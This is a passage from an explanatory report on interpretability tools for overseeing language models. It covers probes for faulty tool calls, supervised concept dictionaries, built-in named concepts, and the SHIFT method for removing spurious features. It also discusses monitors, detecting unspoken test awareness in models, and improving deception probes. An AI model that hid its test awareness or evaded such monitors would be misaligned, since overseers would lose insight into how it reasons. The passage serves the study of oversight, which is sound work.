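Other concepts are much harder to detect. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) tested probes for mistakes in the commands that models send to external tools. At a threshold that caught 90% of mistakes, the probes flagged an average of about 34% of correct calls in models with 70 billion parameters, and between 50% and 60% in models with about 8 billion. If 50 of 1,000 calls were wrong, the larger models' probes would catch 45 of them and raise about 323 false alarms. That is too many for the probes to be useful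 as an alarm, but checking only the flagged calls could still reduce the number of second checks by almost two-thirds.

### Building concepts in

Developers can also give chosen concepts their own directions from the start. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, call the result a supervised feature dictionary. Their example uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small tends to complete with "Mary". They labelled each sentence with the recipient's name, the repeated name and the order of the names. The direction for a recipient called Mary is then

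*u*(Mary) = average activation when Mary is the recipient − average activation over all sentences

and the dictionary reconstructs an activation as the overall average plus one direction for each of the three properties.

Makelov and colleagues built their dictionary as a standard for judging SAEs. Editing its directions gave precise control over the model's answers, and some SAEs trained without labels on the task's own sentences allowed edits that were about as effective. A developer could also use one of the dictionary's directions as a detector, much like the difference between averages that did well on AXBENCH.

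Every example needs a label for every property. A program that writes the sentences can label them automatically, but real conversations need annotation. Properties also tend to occur together in real conversations. Suppose 90% of phishing requests are in English but only 60% of all requests are. The average for phishing then includes 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 of the direction for English, so a detector built from it would partly respond to the language. The method also assumes that a property always has the same strength, which suits names better than properties that vary in degree, such as how threatening a message is.

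A more ambitious version trains the whole language model around named concepts. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) at the company Guide Labs did this with the 8-billion-parameter model Steerling-8B. They extracted tags from millions of documents, merged them into more than 33,000 concepts and trained an annotator that labelled over a trillion tokens of text. A module just before the model's output splits each activation into named concepts, a learned part for unknown concepts and a remainder. The model's score for each possible next word is exactly the sum of these parts' contributions.

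The module takes up 4% of the model's parameters. On average, Steerling-8B's benchmark scores were within about 10% of those of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. Building in named concepts therefore seems practical, at least at this size. A monitor could then read a quantity that demonstrably contributes to the output.

However, a newly discovered concept won't be on the list. The developers would have to find it in the unknown part, if it is there, or train again with a longer list. A name from an automatic annotator doesn't guarantee high recall either, so the company in the chatbot example would still need fresh data, a threshold and a search for missed cases.

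### Removing what a classifier shouldn't use

The routes that train on labels fail if every available example contains the same spurious cue. Marks and colleagues designed a method for this situation and introduced it in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). They call it SHIFT, for Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming. It has four steps:

1. Train a classifier on the available data and find the SAE features that contribute most to its accuracy.
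2. Have a person read the texts that activate each feature and decide whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. If necessary, retrain the classifier on the same data with those features still at zero.

The test used short professional biographies. In the training set, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. A classifier for gender and one for profession would both fit these labels perfectly, and collecting more biographies of the same kind wouldn't distinguish them. When Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on Pythia-70M, a very small model, it mostly learned gender. On a balanced set, with men and women in both professions, it identified gender 87.4% of the time and profession 61.9% of the time.

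The researchers found 67 features that mattered to the classifier and judged 55 of them irrelevant, such as features that promote words associated with women. Removing those 55 raised the accuracy on profession to 88.5%, and retraining raised it to 93.1%, matching the accuracy of a classifier trained on balanced data. The same approach didn't work with neurons because almost none were interpretable. Even when they used the balanced labels to choose which neurons to remove, accuracy reached only 75.5%.

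One reader objected that the SAEs' training text must have included male nurses, so SHIFT had indirectly used examples that separate gender from profession. Marks replied that the biographies in the training set would probably have been enough to interpret the features, since some of the features were active only on female pronouns.

A later post, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, showed that deleting pronouns and gendered titles such as "Mr" from the training biographies worked nearly as well as SHIFT, without an SAE.

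| Method | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1% | 89.0% |
| Removing only the 10 features closest to the input | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| Deleting gendered words, classifier on layer 4 | 86.5% | not reported |
| Deleting gendered words, classifier on layer 1 | 93.7% | 89.2% |
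| Training on balanced data | 93.0% | 91.9% |

The worst group is the combination of gender and profession on which the classifier performs worst. At layer 4, which SHIFT used, deleting words was 6.6 percentage points less accurate than SHIFT with retraining. Deletion matched SHIFT only at layer 1, and a developer without balanced data couldn't have measured which layer was better. Deletion also requires knowing about the gender problem in advance, while SHIFT can reveal it. Still, 10 features that represent individual words account for most of SHIFT's improvement, so SHIFT may have worked largely by indirectly removing gendered words. If so, it could fail on concepts that no list of words captures.

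SHIFT needs SAEs for many parts of the model, which take a lot of computation to train, and a person has to read the features. Later work reduced this effort. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024), a language model judged the features instead. The method in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) matched or slightly beat SHIFT on the biographies with fewer features and much less computation. Neither result addresses the objection that the biographies were too easy. On the harder problem of detecting attacks on AI systems, Fomin used an automatic rule to choose which features to remove, and removing them hardly improved performance on new datasets.

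### Whether the missing data are out of reach

SHIFT is meant for overseeing a model's cognition when no data isolate the part of concern. This oversight means checking how the model reaches its answers as well as whether they are right. Marks sees most of interpretability's value in problems of this kind.

In *Discriminating behaviorally identical classifiers*, Marks describes two classifiers that give the same answer on every input the developers can label, though one does so for the wrong reason and will fail elsewhere. The developers have to identify the good one without labelled examples on which the two disagree. For instance, one classifier might judge whether a statement is true and the other whether clever people would believe it, and both give the same answers on statements that people can check reliably.

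But Marks concedes in *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects* that interpretability is unlikely to beat ordinary machine learning when the behaviour is easy to produce and recognise. One such task is building accurate classifiers from representative data, which is how most of the monitors described above work.

The objection to Marks's view is that developers could usually create the missing data. Changing the names and pronouns in a few hundred of the biographies would have produced examples of male nurses and female professors. In the cyber-misuse work, experts and language models wrote both the attacks and the harmless requests that resemble them. The objection seems right for monitors of what users ask.

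The case for Marks is stronger when the target is something inside the model that its output never reveals, such as unspoken awareness of being tested. Donnelly and colleagues had to train a special model to get labels for this awareness, and putting more effort into prompts won't directly produce them for an ordinary model.

But SHIFT may not help much there either. Marks expects its second step to fail completely when a person has to tell a feature for "true" from one for "true according to smart humans", because the same texts would activate both. Some cases would be easier, since a truth classifier's reliance on a feature for how clever the person asking is, for example, would be an obvious warning sign. *SHIFT relies on token-level features* mentions promising results on more complex datasets, but in fairly artificial settings, and proposes using SHIFT to improve an existing deception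 probe as a more demanding test.
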